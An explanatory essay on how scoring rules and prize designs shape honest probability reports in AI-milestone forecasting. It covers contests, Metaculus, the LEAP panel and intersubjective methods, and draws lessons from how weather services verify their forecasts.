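Even a plain cash payment can reward a dishonest report. Suppose organizers pay $100 × (1 − Brier score) to someone who has no other money, and for whom $100 is worth only twice as much as $25. If this person believes a milestone has a 10% chance, their best report is about 17%, because reporting 17% instead of 10% raises the payment from $19 to $31 if the milestone happens. For someone with a salary and savings, the effect is too small to notice. Prizes based on rank distort reports much more.

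### Prizes for the top places

Most real contests pay only the best-ranked forecasters. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give some practical reasons for this. One large prize, such as the $1 million Netflix Prize, attracts more attention than many small payments and requires fewer transactions. The prize can also be a title. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference. Most of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel earned the title by ranking in the top 2% in a tournament like this.

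Suppose Rosa believes a milestone has an 80% chance, and she knows her only rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the milestone doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 91%, she wins whenever it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.012 and makes her four times as likely to win.

A forecaster with moderate views can have no chance of winning a contest if he reports them honestly. If Sam believes 50% and his two rivals say 10% and 90%, one of them will beat him whatever happens. Saying 95% worsens his expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.45 but gives him an even chance of winning. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%. They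 also worked out how a decision-maker could adjust the reported probabilities, but this is hard without knowing how much each forecaster cares about winning.

Some contestants do choose their forecasts to improve their chances of placing well. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle for forecasting college basketball games. He explained afterwards that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

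Adding more questions doesn't necessarily help an honest forecaster win, especially when one hidden factor drives them all. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits AI milestones well. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each milestone on a list a 75% chance, or slow, giving each a 25% chance. The right forecast for every milestone is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If the list is long enough, a forecaster who says 75% throughout will score about 0.19 if progress is fast, and one who says 25% throughout will score about 0.19 if it is slow. The forecaster with the right probabilities therefore loses to one of them either way, although each of them has a worse expected score (0.31).

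The best forecaster in a contest can gain by being too moderate, even when there are many independent questions. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, contradicting a common assumption that contests reward honesty once there are enough questions. Suppose Tess knows the true chance of each of 25 milestones, which is always 20% or 80%, while her rival says 50% every time. If Tess is honest, she wins unless at least nine milestones go against the odds, so she has a 95% chance of winning. If she says 35% and 65% instead, she wins unless at least eleven do, so her chance rises to 99%. Her average score is worse, but she is less likely to lose.

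Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants report close to the truth when both think they could win and each is unsure enough about the other's reports. These conditions are more likely with a modest number of questions, since a long contest shows who is better. But people who expect to lose exaggerate and people who expect to win hedge, so a reader of contest forecasts can't apply the same correction to everyone.

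Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. A simple average tends to be too moderate when each person has only part of the evidence, and exaggeration offsets this. In practice, however, methods that collect the forecasts and then move their average toward the extremes do better than simple averaging, and they can use honest reports.

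### Drawing the winner by lot

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can be strictly proper. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report will always do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to draw the winner by lot and give better forecasters better odds. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

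1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

The forecasters' chances of winning the lottery always add up to 1. Nobody can change the other forecasters' scores, so each person maximizes their chance of winning by reporting honestly, which minimizes their own expected Brier score. Under the lottery, Rosa has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.9% chance if she says 91%. The lottery also works for people who dislike risk, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize.

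With several questions, the organizers average each person's chances of winning over the questions. This method stays strictly proper even if the outcomes are linked, which makes it suitable for AI milestones, but it barely rewards skill. If the median expert and the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament had competed on the Olympiad question alone, the expert, who forecast 8.6%, would have beaten the superforecaster, who forecast 2.3%, only 56% of the time. In a contest between LEAP's 339 experts, an average expert would have a 0.295% chance of winning, and someone whose average Brier score was 0.05 better than the others' would have a 0.31% chance. Even a perfect forecaster's chance could not exceed 2/n, where n is the number of contestants, or 0.59% in this case.

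Witkowski and colleagues also designed a version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. This version is strictly proper only if forecasters think that learning about one question would tell them nothing about the others, and people who forecast AI milestones will rarely think that.

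This kind of lottery also requires a bounded scoring rule, and the log score is unbounded. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no strictly proper contest can favor the forecaster who is most accurate by the log score. Organizers who prefer the log score for rare, dangerous capabilities therefore can't combine it with the lottery.

Contests can favor good forecasters more strongly if they don't guarantee exactly honest reports. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proposes contests that keep reports close to people's beliefs. In the best-known version, a forecaster's chance of winning falls exponentially with their total penalty. Frongillo and colleagues extended the guarantee to linked questions, but for 339 forecasters and a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best, their formula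 gives about 436,000 questions, even if each is almost independent of the rest. LEAP asks about 60 to 70 a year. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer questions might be enough in practice.

### Metaculus's scores and prizes

Metaculus publishes two main scores, both based on the log score and both written so that higher is better. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every possible outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no question it equals

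100 − 144 × log penalty

Under the Baseline score, a forecast of 50% gets 0, and a forecast of 80% gets +68 if the answer is "yes" and −132 if it is "no". The score is proper, but it rewards choosing easy questions. Someone who is rightly 99% sure of an answer can expect 92 points, compared with 3 for someone who is rightly 60% sure.

The Peer score reduces this problem. It is 100 times the result of taking the other forecasters' average log penalty on the same question and subtracting the forecaster's own. One forecaster can't affect the others' penalties, so this score is proper too. But people could get good scores by copying the platform's Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, because it is more accurate than most individuals. Many tournament questions therefore hide it for an initial period. Forecasting in that period can count for half or all of a person's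 coverage, which is the share of the question's lifetime for which they had a forecast in place.

Metaculus averages both scores over a question's scheduled life, and if the milestone happens early, it records 0 for the remaining time. Suppose a question is scheduled to run for 15 years, the milestone happens after three, and a forecaster had said 80% from the start. The zeros reduce their Baseline score from 68 to 14. This looks unfair, but it keeps the rule proper.

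Suppose a milestone has a 2% chance of happening in each of the next ten years, so the true probability that it happens within ten years is 20%. If the score were averaged only over the years until the milestone happened, the first year's forecast would make up the whole score if the milestone happened that year, but only a tenth of it if nothing happened for ten years. The best forecast to give in the first year would then be 42%. Scoring the years after the milestone as 0 gives the first year's forecast the same weight in every case, which makes 20% the best forecast again.

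Tournament prizes bring back some of the incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares of the totals, with nothing for negative totals. Because of the squaring, a lucky high score raises a forecaster's prize more than an unlucky low score reduces it. Suppose one question is left, everyone else says 70%, and a forecaster thinks the probability is 80%. If they already have 1,000 points, their best report is about 81%. If they have 100, it is 99.9%, the highest Metaculus allows.

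A forecaster with 100 points earns only a hundredth of the prize for 1,000, so little money is at stake. Metaculus considers this way of awarding prizes "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters if a tournament has enough independent questions, and it gives less weight to highly correlated questions. A tournament with a dozen AI milestones wouldn't have enough independent questions, because most contestants' totals would be small compared with the luck involved in a single question.

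### Waiting for the payment

Delaying payment weakens the incentive to forecast carefully, even when it doesn't change which report is best for the forecaster. Under a payment of $100 × (1 − Brier score), a forecast that is off by ten percentage points lowers the payment by $1 on average. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, losing $1 in 15 years is like losing 24 cents today. Forecasters who take the question seriously probably have reasons other than the payment.

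The timing of the payment can also change the best report. Suppose organizers pay as soon as a question resolves. A question about 2040 might resolve "yes" in 2030 but can't resolve "no" until the end of 2040, so an accurate "yes" pays ten years sooner. Let v₁ be the value to the forecaster of a dollar paid after a "yes" and v₀ its value after a "no". If someone believes the probability is q, the odds they should report are

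q/(1 − q) × v₁/v₀

This is true for any strictly proper rule, because valuing money more in one outcome has the same effect as believing that outcome is more likely. The table gives some examples.

| Situation | v₁/v₀ | Belief | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" pays ten years sooner, 5% discount rate | 1.63 | 30% | 41% |
| "Yes" pays ten years sooner, 10% discount rate | 2.59 | 30% | 53% |
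| Money is worth half as much if AGI arrives | 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| The prize is worth a tenth as much after a catastrophe | 0.1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Nobody is left to collect the prize | 0 | 10% | 0% |

Organizers can fix the timing problem by paying everyone on the same date whatever the outcome, though some forecasters will wait longer for their money. Paying interest on the money held after an early result would make the wait less costly.

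Another approach is to ask questions that resolve sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Quick results also give people a chance to learn. In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment on AI benchmarks, both machine learning researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it. Paying for short-run accuracy works well for motivating short-run forecasts. It motivates honest forecasts about 2040 only if people expect their short-run and long-run forecasts to affect their reputation together, and in the 2022 tournament there was little relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks.

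Using AI forecasters avoids the problem of paying people years after they make a forecast. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but AI progress has been an exception. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI forecasters learn from questions that have resolved, so the shortage of long-run outcomes affects them too.

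### Payments after a catastrophe

The last two rows of the table apply to very important questions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

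A forecaster who survives a catastrophe might get little use out of a prize. No payment can reward an accurate warning of human extinction, and any payment made if it doesn't happen favors reporting 0%. Paying in advance and asking for the money back later doesn't help either, because nobody would be there to return or collect it.

Forecasters already gain little by reporting honestly on distant questions, and the possibility of extinction reduces that gain further. Even if the $100 payment kept its full value, someone who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0% would lose only one cent on average, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. The experts who joined LEAP were 37 on average, so they would be about 112 when the 2100 questions resolve.

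The panelists' answers are still worth having. Most people won't lie on a survey to earn one cent, and some care a lot about getting such questions right. But this honesty and care don't come from the scoring rule, and organizers can't use prizes to find out who thought hardest about the questions.

### Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

Scoring gives forecasters a stake in whether the event happens. Someone who said 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if the milestone doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does, so under the $100 payment they earn $90 more if it doesn't. Someone who said 50% earns the same either way. Few people would delay an AI model to win $90, but a large contest prize for forecasting one company's release date could tempt an employee who can influence that date.

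LEAP recruits people who can affect the outcomes they forecast. Of its 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and another 119 panelists work on AI policy. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system by 2030, and some of the policy experts may advise those governments. Murphy and colleagues report that several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. This avoids one conflict of interest but loses the best-informed answers.

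Other questions depend on what one person says, and a forecaster with a large stake could try to persuade that person. For example, the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

A forecast can also change the outcome if people believe it. Suppose a government will impose safeguards if its adviser, Vic, puts the chance of an AI disaster above 10%. Without safeguards the chance is 20%, and with them it is 5%. Any forecast above 10% therefore lowers the chance to 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 20%, so no number Vic announces will match the true probability. His expected Brier score is 0.07 if he says 20%, but 0.05 if he says just over 10%, so he does best by giving the mildest warning that still triggers the safeguards.

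Asking for two forecasts solves this. Forecasters can say 20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. The institute's 2026 risk survey similarly asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. But half the forecasts can never be scored, because their condition won't come true. Alexander adds that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

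### Bayesian truth serum

Organizers can score forecasts against other people's forecasts if the outcome is too distant, vague or catastrophic to base payments on. This is called intersubjective scoring. The economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed one of the best-known methods, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004.

Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. For example, a panel could answer "yes" or "no" to whether AI will be able to run a company without human help by 2040. Each person then gets two penalties:

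answer penalty = −ln(actual share who gave your answer / typical predicted share)

prediction penalty = Σ (actual share) × ln(actual share / share you predicted)

The typical predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction penalty is summed over all the answers and is lowest for people who predict the shares correctly. The answer penalty is lowest for answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% say "yes" and everyone predicted 25%, the answer penalty is −0.47 for a "yes" and 0.22 for a "no".

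The reason this encourages honesty is that people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone agrees that either 60% or 20% of experts believe "yes", and that these are equally likely. An expert who believes "yes" then considers the 60% case more likely, with a probability of 75%, and expects 50% of experts to agree. An expert who believes "no" expects only 33% to believe "yes". Each therefore thinks that the others, on average, underestimate how common their own opinion is. If everyone else is honest, the expected answer penalties are:

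| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes "yes" | −0.11 | 0.19 |
| Believes "no" | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Honesty is best for both, so it is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. There are other equilibria. If everyone gave the opposite of their true answer and predicted accordingly, the penalties would be the same as under honesty. If everyone said "no" and predicted that everyone would, all the penalties would be 0. Honesty gives a slightly lower average answer penalty (−0.07 in this example), but this may not be enough to make people choose it.

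The proof also assumes a large group whose members start from the same view of how opinions might be distributed. A shared starting view is doubtful for AI, where beliefs about what most experts think often differ between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, published in 2012. They told some respondents that the size of a charity donation would depend on how honestly they answered. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. This suggests that the incentive makes people more candid about past behavior, but it may not make them forecast more carefully.

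### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021, a method that divides skilled forecasters into two groups. Each person gives their own forecast and predicts the other group's median forecast. The penalty is the squared difference between that prediction and the actual median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends the method for questions about threats to humanity.

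When two groups of forecasters are each scored on how well they predict the other's median, and the members of the other group are skilled and trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best prediction is usually their own best estimate of the answer. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to try to find the truth. But it is also an equilibrium for both groups to say 50%, or to repeat last year's number, if each expects the other to do so.

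Shared mistakes are a more realistic problem than coordination. On the Olympiad question, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded an expert for predicting the superforecasters' 2.3%, although the experts' own 8.6% was closer to the truth. The method doesn't reward people for reporting that others underestimate AI progress. Asking for both a personal forecast and a prediction of the other group's median records the disagreement, but forecasters are paid only for the prediction.

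In an experiment on questions with known answers, Karger and colleagues found that reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from an ordinary proper scoring rule. That is encouraging for questions where good forecasters can find similar evidence, but it is weaker support for using the method to forecast AGI in 2060, where nobody can check whether the groups agree because they are right or because they have read the same articles.

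### Self-resolving markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores forecasters against a better-informed forecaster's report instead of the true outcome. People report their probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, the market has a fixed probability of ending, so a 10% probability gives ten reports on average. The last report is then used to score everyone else except a few forecasters near the end, who need some other payment, such as a flat fee.

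If the final report is r, someone who said p gets the penalty

−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

When the log score uses the final report, a fraction r, as the outcome, a forecaster's best report is the value she expects r to have on average. Suppose Uma's estimate is 30%, and she thinks later evidence has a one in three chance of moving the final report to 60% and a two in three chance of moving it to 15%. The average is 30%, which matches her own estimate. This works whenever the later forecasters are honest and know everything she knows, because if she expected their final report to be higher on average, she should already have raised her own estimate.

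The random ending keeps people from knowing which forecaster will be last. If they knew, they could bribe or pressure that forecaster, and the forecasters just before the end would have little reason to do their own research.

Forecasters can also ignore their evidence and repeat the previous number, and this is an equilibrium if they expect everyone after them to do the same. They might even get a smaller penalty this way. If everyone repeats 1%, each gets a penalty of 0.056, compared with 0.61 if everyone honestly reports 30%. Organizers can remove the reward for agreeing on an extreme number by paying people only for how much they improve on the previous report, but repeating the previous number would still be an equilibrium.

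*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an ordinary market that settles at its own final price as a bubble with no fundamental value. In one project on whether research findings would replicate, the replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. The markets had correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had thought they were betting on real results, so this is no evidence for self-resolving markets. Srinivasan and colleagues' design at least gives a reason to expect an honest equilibrium, but only experiments can show whether people would settle on it when the question is about AI in 2050.

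### How the LEAP panel pays and scores

LEAP is the best working example of these choices. Most of the money it pays doesn't depend on accuracy. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey, and superforecasters get half that. Members of the public get $8 a survey. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, about twice as long as the median expert, and earned about a quarter as much per hour. Flat fees give people no reason to misreport, but also no reason to work hard. To limit careless answers, the organizers removed participants who both answered unusually fast and wrote very short explanations, which excluded 0.5% of the experts and 2.5% of the public.

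Prizes for accuracy come on top. Murphy and colleagues use a different proper rule for each kind of answer:

| What panelists report | Scoring rule | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | Brier score | The believed probability |
| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | Quantile loss | The believed percentiles |
| A single number | Squared error | The believed mean |

Human and language model judges also award prizes for the best written explanations. The organizers keep the judging criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

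Murphy and colleagues plan to normalize scores so they can compare questions of different difficulty and in different units. This is usually done by subtracting the average score on the question and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the other forecasters' average doesn't affect a forecaster's incentive to report honestly, because the forecaster can't change that average. Dividing can distort that incentive if the divisor depends on the outcome, as Witkowski and colleagues point out for a similar method.

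Suppose half the panel gives a milestone a 5% chance and half gives it 15%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.09 if the milestone happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing each score by that standard deviation makes an error of the same size count nine times as much when the milestone doesn't happen. Someone who believes the chance is 10% would then get the best expected score by reporting 1.2%. Organizers can avoid this by choosing the divisor before the outcome is known, for example by calculating how much the scores would vary if the panel's average forecast were right. Murphy and colleagues have left the full details of their method for later.

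The panel settles questions with published data or commissioned research where possible. If there are no such data, panelists estimate the true value on the resolution date, and the organizers use these estimates as the answer. A third option is an intersubjective method, which scores forecasts against the panel's own forecasts. None of the questions in the first three surveys uses this option, and the Forecasting Research Institute is running experiments to choose between methods. The candidates include reciprocal scoring and choice matching, which both reward honest answers without a known outcome.

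Scoring forecasts against the panel's later opinion gives panelists a reason to predict each other's opinions instead of what will happen in the world. One question in the first survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the original report presented this as the chance that progress would be rapid.

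titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect about 86% of panelists to recognize it if it happens, and about 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Squared error rewards the mean, so their best answer is 35%. If the organizers had used absolute error, which rewards the median, it would have been 20%. The answer therefore depends on the scoring rule, the person's view of AI and their opinion of the panel. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question as asking for a probability.

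The institute corrected the wording of its report. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended the design with the example of a stubborn expert who will call progress "rapid" no matter what happens. Asking that expert what the other experts will say still produces useful information, and researchers can reward accurate answers. That is a good argument for including such questions, but a reader can't learn what experts think about AI from these answers alone.

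The same problem affects LEAP's AGI forecast, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI by 2050 but thinks the panel will be slow to agree should give a later date. Panelists who forecast early dates will also vote on whether AGI exists, although one vote among hundreds rarely changes a majority.

titotal suggests asking panelists directly how likely they think each scenario is, then asking what they expect the panel to say. The organizers could score the second answer in 2030, and would have the first as a record of what people believed.

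## How weather services check their forecasts, and what carries over

LEAP's organizers chose their scoring rules early but left part of the method for later. Weather services settle the method first, apply it to every forecast and publish the results each year. They can do this partly because they learn within days whether a forecast was right, which has given them far more practice than AI forecasters. Some of their habits also work for forecasts that take ten years to resolve.

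### One hurricane season

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and wind speed of each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", its reconstruction of each storm from all the data that came in. The center's *Forecast Verification* lists the rules and the years they changed.

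If a storm changes unexpectedly between two regular forecasts, the center issues a special forecast but still scores the original. Before 2005, the special forecast overwrote the original in the database, which probably removed some forecasts that had just gone wrong. People who forecast AI capability also revise after surprises, and a platform that kept only their latest forecasts would have the same problem.

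The table gives 2025 Atlantic results from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Position errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time ahead | Position error | Reference forecast's error | Skill, position | Skill, wind speed | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.1 | 41.5 | 52% | 27% | 215 |
| 2 days | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72% | 41% | 148 |
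| 3 days | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71% | 50% | 111 |
| 4 days | 110.5 | 381.4 | 71% | 51% | 83 |
| 5 days | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63% | 46% | 64 |

Skill here is the skill score, the share by which a forecaster improves on a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average penalty) / (reference forecast's average penalty)

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, one who matches the reference gets 0%, and one who does worse gets a negative score. The reference for position is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere.

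The position error is eight times larger at five days than at 12 hours, but skill relative to the reference forecast rises before it falls. Over 12 hours, a storm mostly keeps moving as it was, so the reference is hard to beat. Something similar probably happens with AI. "No change" is a good forecast of next month's best benchmark score but a poor forecast of the best score in 2030, and forecasters may improve on it most somewhere in between. A single average over all horizons would hide this, so panels should report their scores by lead time, the time between the forecast and the date it is about.

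The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also reports how many days ahead its forecasts stay good. One of its main scores is the lead time at which the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal drops to 80%. An AI panel could publish a similar figure, such as how many months ahead its median forecast still beats a trend line by 20%.

Forecasts are harder to improve at longer lead times, and they become less detailed. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system upgrade improved the CRPS of winter temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that ECMWF's advisory committee found no statistically robust increase in skill for weeks three and four. The US outlooks for weeks three and four have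 only two classes (Gottschalck, 2026, *CPC Weeks 3-4 Temperature and Precipitation Outlooks*), but LEAP asks for the same percentiles for 2030 as for a few months ahead.

The hurricane center scores a forecast only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the target time, since a storm that has dissipated has no position to compare. The five-day errors therefore cover only storms that lasted, a different set from the storms in the 12-hour errors. AI forecast scores would have the same kind of gap if companies stopped reporting a benchmark.

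The center compares forecasters only on the same cases, which makes those comparisons fairer. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model had an average error of 41.4 nautical miles two days ahead, against 49.2 for the official forecasts on the 135 cases that all the compared models covered. The average for all official forecasts was 53.4, but that included the first two storms, when the model wasn't available. About a third of the gap between 41.4 and 53.4 therefore came from the difference in cases.

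Weather centers in different countries also follow common rules for scoring forecasts. ECMWF describes procedures that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, set so that centers' scores can be compared. AI forecasting has no such standard. Metaculus averages log scores over time, while LEAP uses Brier scores and quantile loss, so nobody can tell from the published scores whether Metaculus's or LEAP's forecasters are better.

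The WMO comparison also shows that the ranking of weather centers can depend on what their forecasts are checked against. When each center checks its tropical wind forecasts against its own reconstruction of the weather, smoother forecasts have an advantage, and ECMWF doesn't lead at one of the two altitudes at short range. When the forecasts are checked against direct observations, ECMWF has the smallest overall error. The LEAP panel will grade its own AGI forecasts, so an outside judgment would be a useful second check.

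### Choosing what to compare with

Raw errors depend on both the forecaster's ability and the difficulty of the task. In 2025 the hurricane center's five-day wind speed errors in the Atlantic were 50% larger than in the previous five years. But many storms strengthened unusually fast, and the reference forecast's errors were 90% larger, so skill rose from 32% to 46%. A year of sudden AI progress would also make most forecasters look worse, and comparing them with a reference would help show whether they were.

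ECMWF scores its current forecasts alongside forecasts made with ERA5, an older version of its system that it no longer improves. From 2022 its skill at forecasting rain dipped, but so did ERA5's, so the weather was probably harder to predict. An AI forecasting panel could make the same comparison by choosing a simple rule now and applying it unchanged to every later set of questions. To get a probability distribution from ERA5's single number, ECMWF puts a bell curve around it, based on the errors of the previous 30 days. The panel could do the same with a trend line for AI, using the line's own past errors.

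Any reference forecast measures difficulty imperfectly. Critics have argued that the hurricane center should use an average of several models as its reference instead of CLIPER5. In an unpublished study of 1990–2009, the center found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in official position errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues add that CLIPER5 is probably less useful for small samples, such as a single storm. Long-horizon AI forecasts have both long lead times and small samples.

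The next table gives skill scores for the median forecasts from AI Digest's 2025 survey. The reference forecast is "no change" from the best result at the time, including results from OpenAI's o3 model.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Error of the median | Error of "no change" | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (points) | 0.7 | 16.7 | 96% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.03 | 0.53 | 94% |
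| OSWorld (points) | 12.6 | 48.1 | 74% |
| Cybench (points) | 20 | 47 | 57% |
| AI companies' revenue ($ billion) | 14.4 | 25.7 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (points) | 7.1 | 9.2 | 23% |

These numbers make the forecasters look more skilled than they are, because "no change" is a poor forecast in a field where scores keep rising. If the reference forecast had been that revenue would triple, its error would have been $16.3 billion and the panel's skill only 12%. If it had been that revenue would quadruple, the panel's skill would have been −24%. An organizer who chooses the reference after seeing the results can therefore decide whether the panel looks skilled.

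The reference should also be based on the same information the forecaster had. The hurricane center runs CLIPER5 on data available at the time, because the version that uses the best track has much lower errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast's skill is 73% measured against the best score before the o3 announcement and 23% measured against the best score after it.

Weather services also use past frequency, known as climatology, as a reference. This works because the past 20 or 30 years are a good guide to how often it rains in April, but for AI it can fail badly. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems between 2000 and 2025, which implies a chance of about 4% a year. Top forecasters gave AI a similar chance, 5%, for 2026, but by late November AI had helped to solve two.

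One response is to use only recent data, as ECMWF does when it defines extreme weather at a station from a moving 15-year sample. But that sample covers over 5,000 days, while the last two years of AI progress contain only a few major milestones. For AI, it seems better to publish a forecast's skill against both "no change" and "the trend continues", and to use past frequency only for events whose rate has been fairly steady.

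Skill scores are good for reporting but risky for paying forecasters, because the divisor depends on the outcome. The same could be true of LEAP's normalized scores. With one question and a reference forecast of 10%, someone who believes 30% would do best by reporting about 0.5%. With thousands of forecasts this effect almost disappears, because one forecast hardly changes the divisor.

Subtracting the reference's score avoids the problem at any sample size. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tests AI forecasting agents on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market price's, so an agent that copies the price gets 0. The market price is a much harder reference than "no change", since an agent can beat it only by knowing something that traders don't.

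### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier score has three parts. To calculate them, a grader groups the forecasts by stated probability. If f is the share of all events that happened, pₖ is the probability stated in group k, and fₖ is the share of events in that group that happened, then

average Brier score = f(1 − f) + average of (pₖ − fₖ)² − average of (fₖ − f)²

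where each group counts in proportion to its size. The first part is the inherent uncertainty of the events, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The second is the calibration error. The third is discrimination, which lowers the penalty.

The table splits the scores of Ana, Ben and Carla. Ana gave 50% every time. Ben gave either 80% or 20%, and the milestones happened at those rates. Carla gave 30% to the five milestones that happened and 10% to the five that didn't.

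| | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Carla's 30% group is off by 0.7 and her 10% group by 0.1, so her calibration error is 0.25, the average of the squares 0.49 and 0.01. Anyone who knew her record could read 30% as "yes" and 10% as "no" and be right every time, if she kept forecasting in the same way. That makes her forecasts much more useful than Ana's, which nobody can improve like that.

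The uncertainty term explains why Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare. If half the milestones on a list happen, a forecaster who always forecasts the overall frequency scores 0.25. If a tenth happen, the same strategy scores 0.09. A panel that scores 0.09 could therefore be excellent or have no skill, depending on the question set.

A reliability diagram shows the calibration part by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the events happened on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Ben's would be at (20%, 20%) and (80%, 80%), and Ana's single point would be at (50%, 50%). Carla's would be at (10%, 0%) and (30%, 100%), far from the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the forecasts were too low. The diagram usually also shows how many forecasts are in each group, because a point based on three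 forecasts is weak evidence.

The hurricane center publishes these diagrams for its forecasts of whether disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. It made 664 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, with probabilities in steps of 10%. The two-day forecasts were close to the diagonal, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day forecasts were too low between 10% and 30%. Many of the 664 forecasts were about the same disturbances, since only 13 tropical storms formed, so the diagrams contain less evidence than 664 independent forecasts would.

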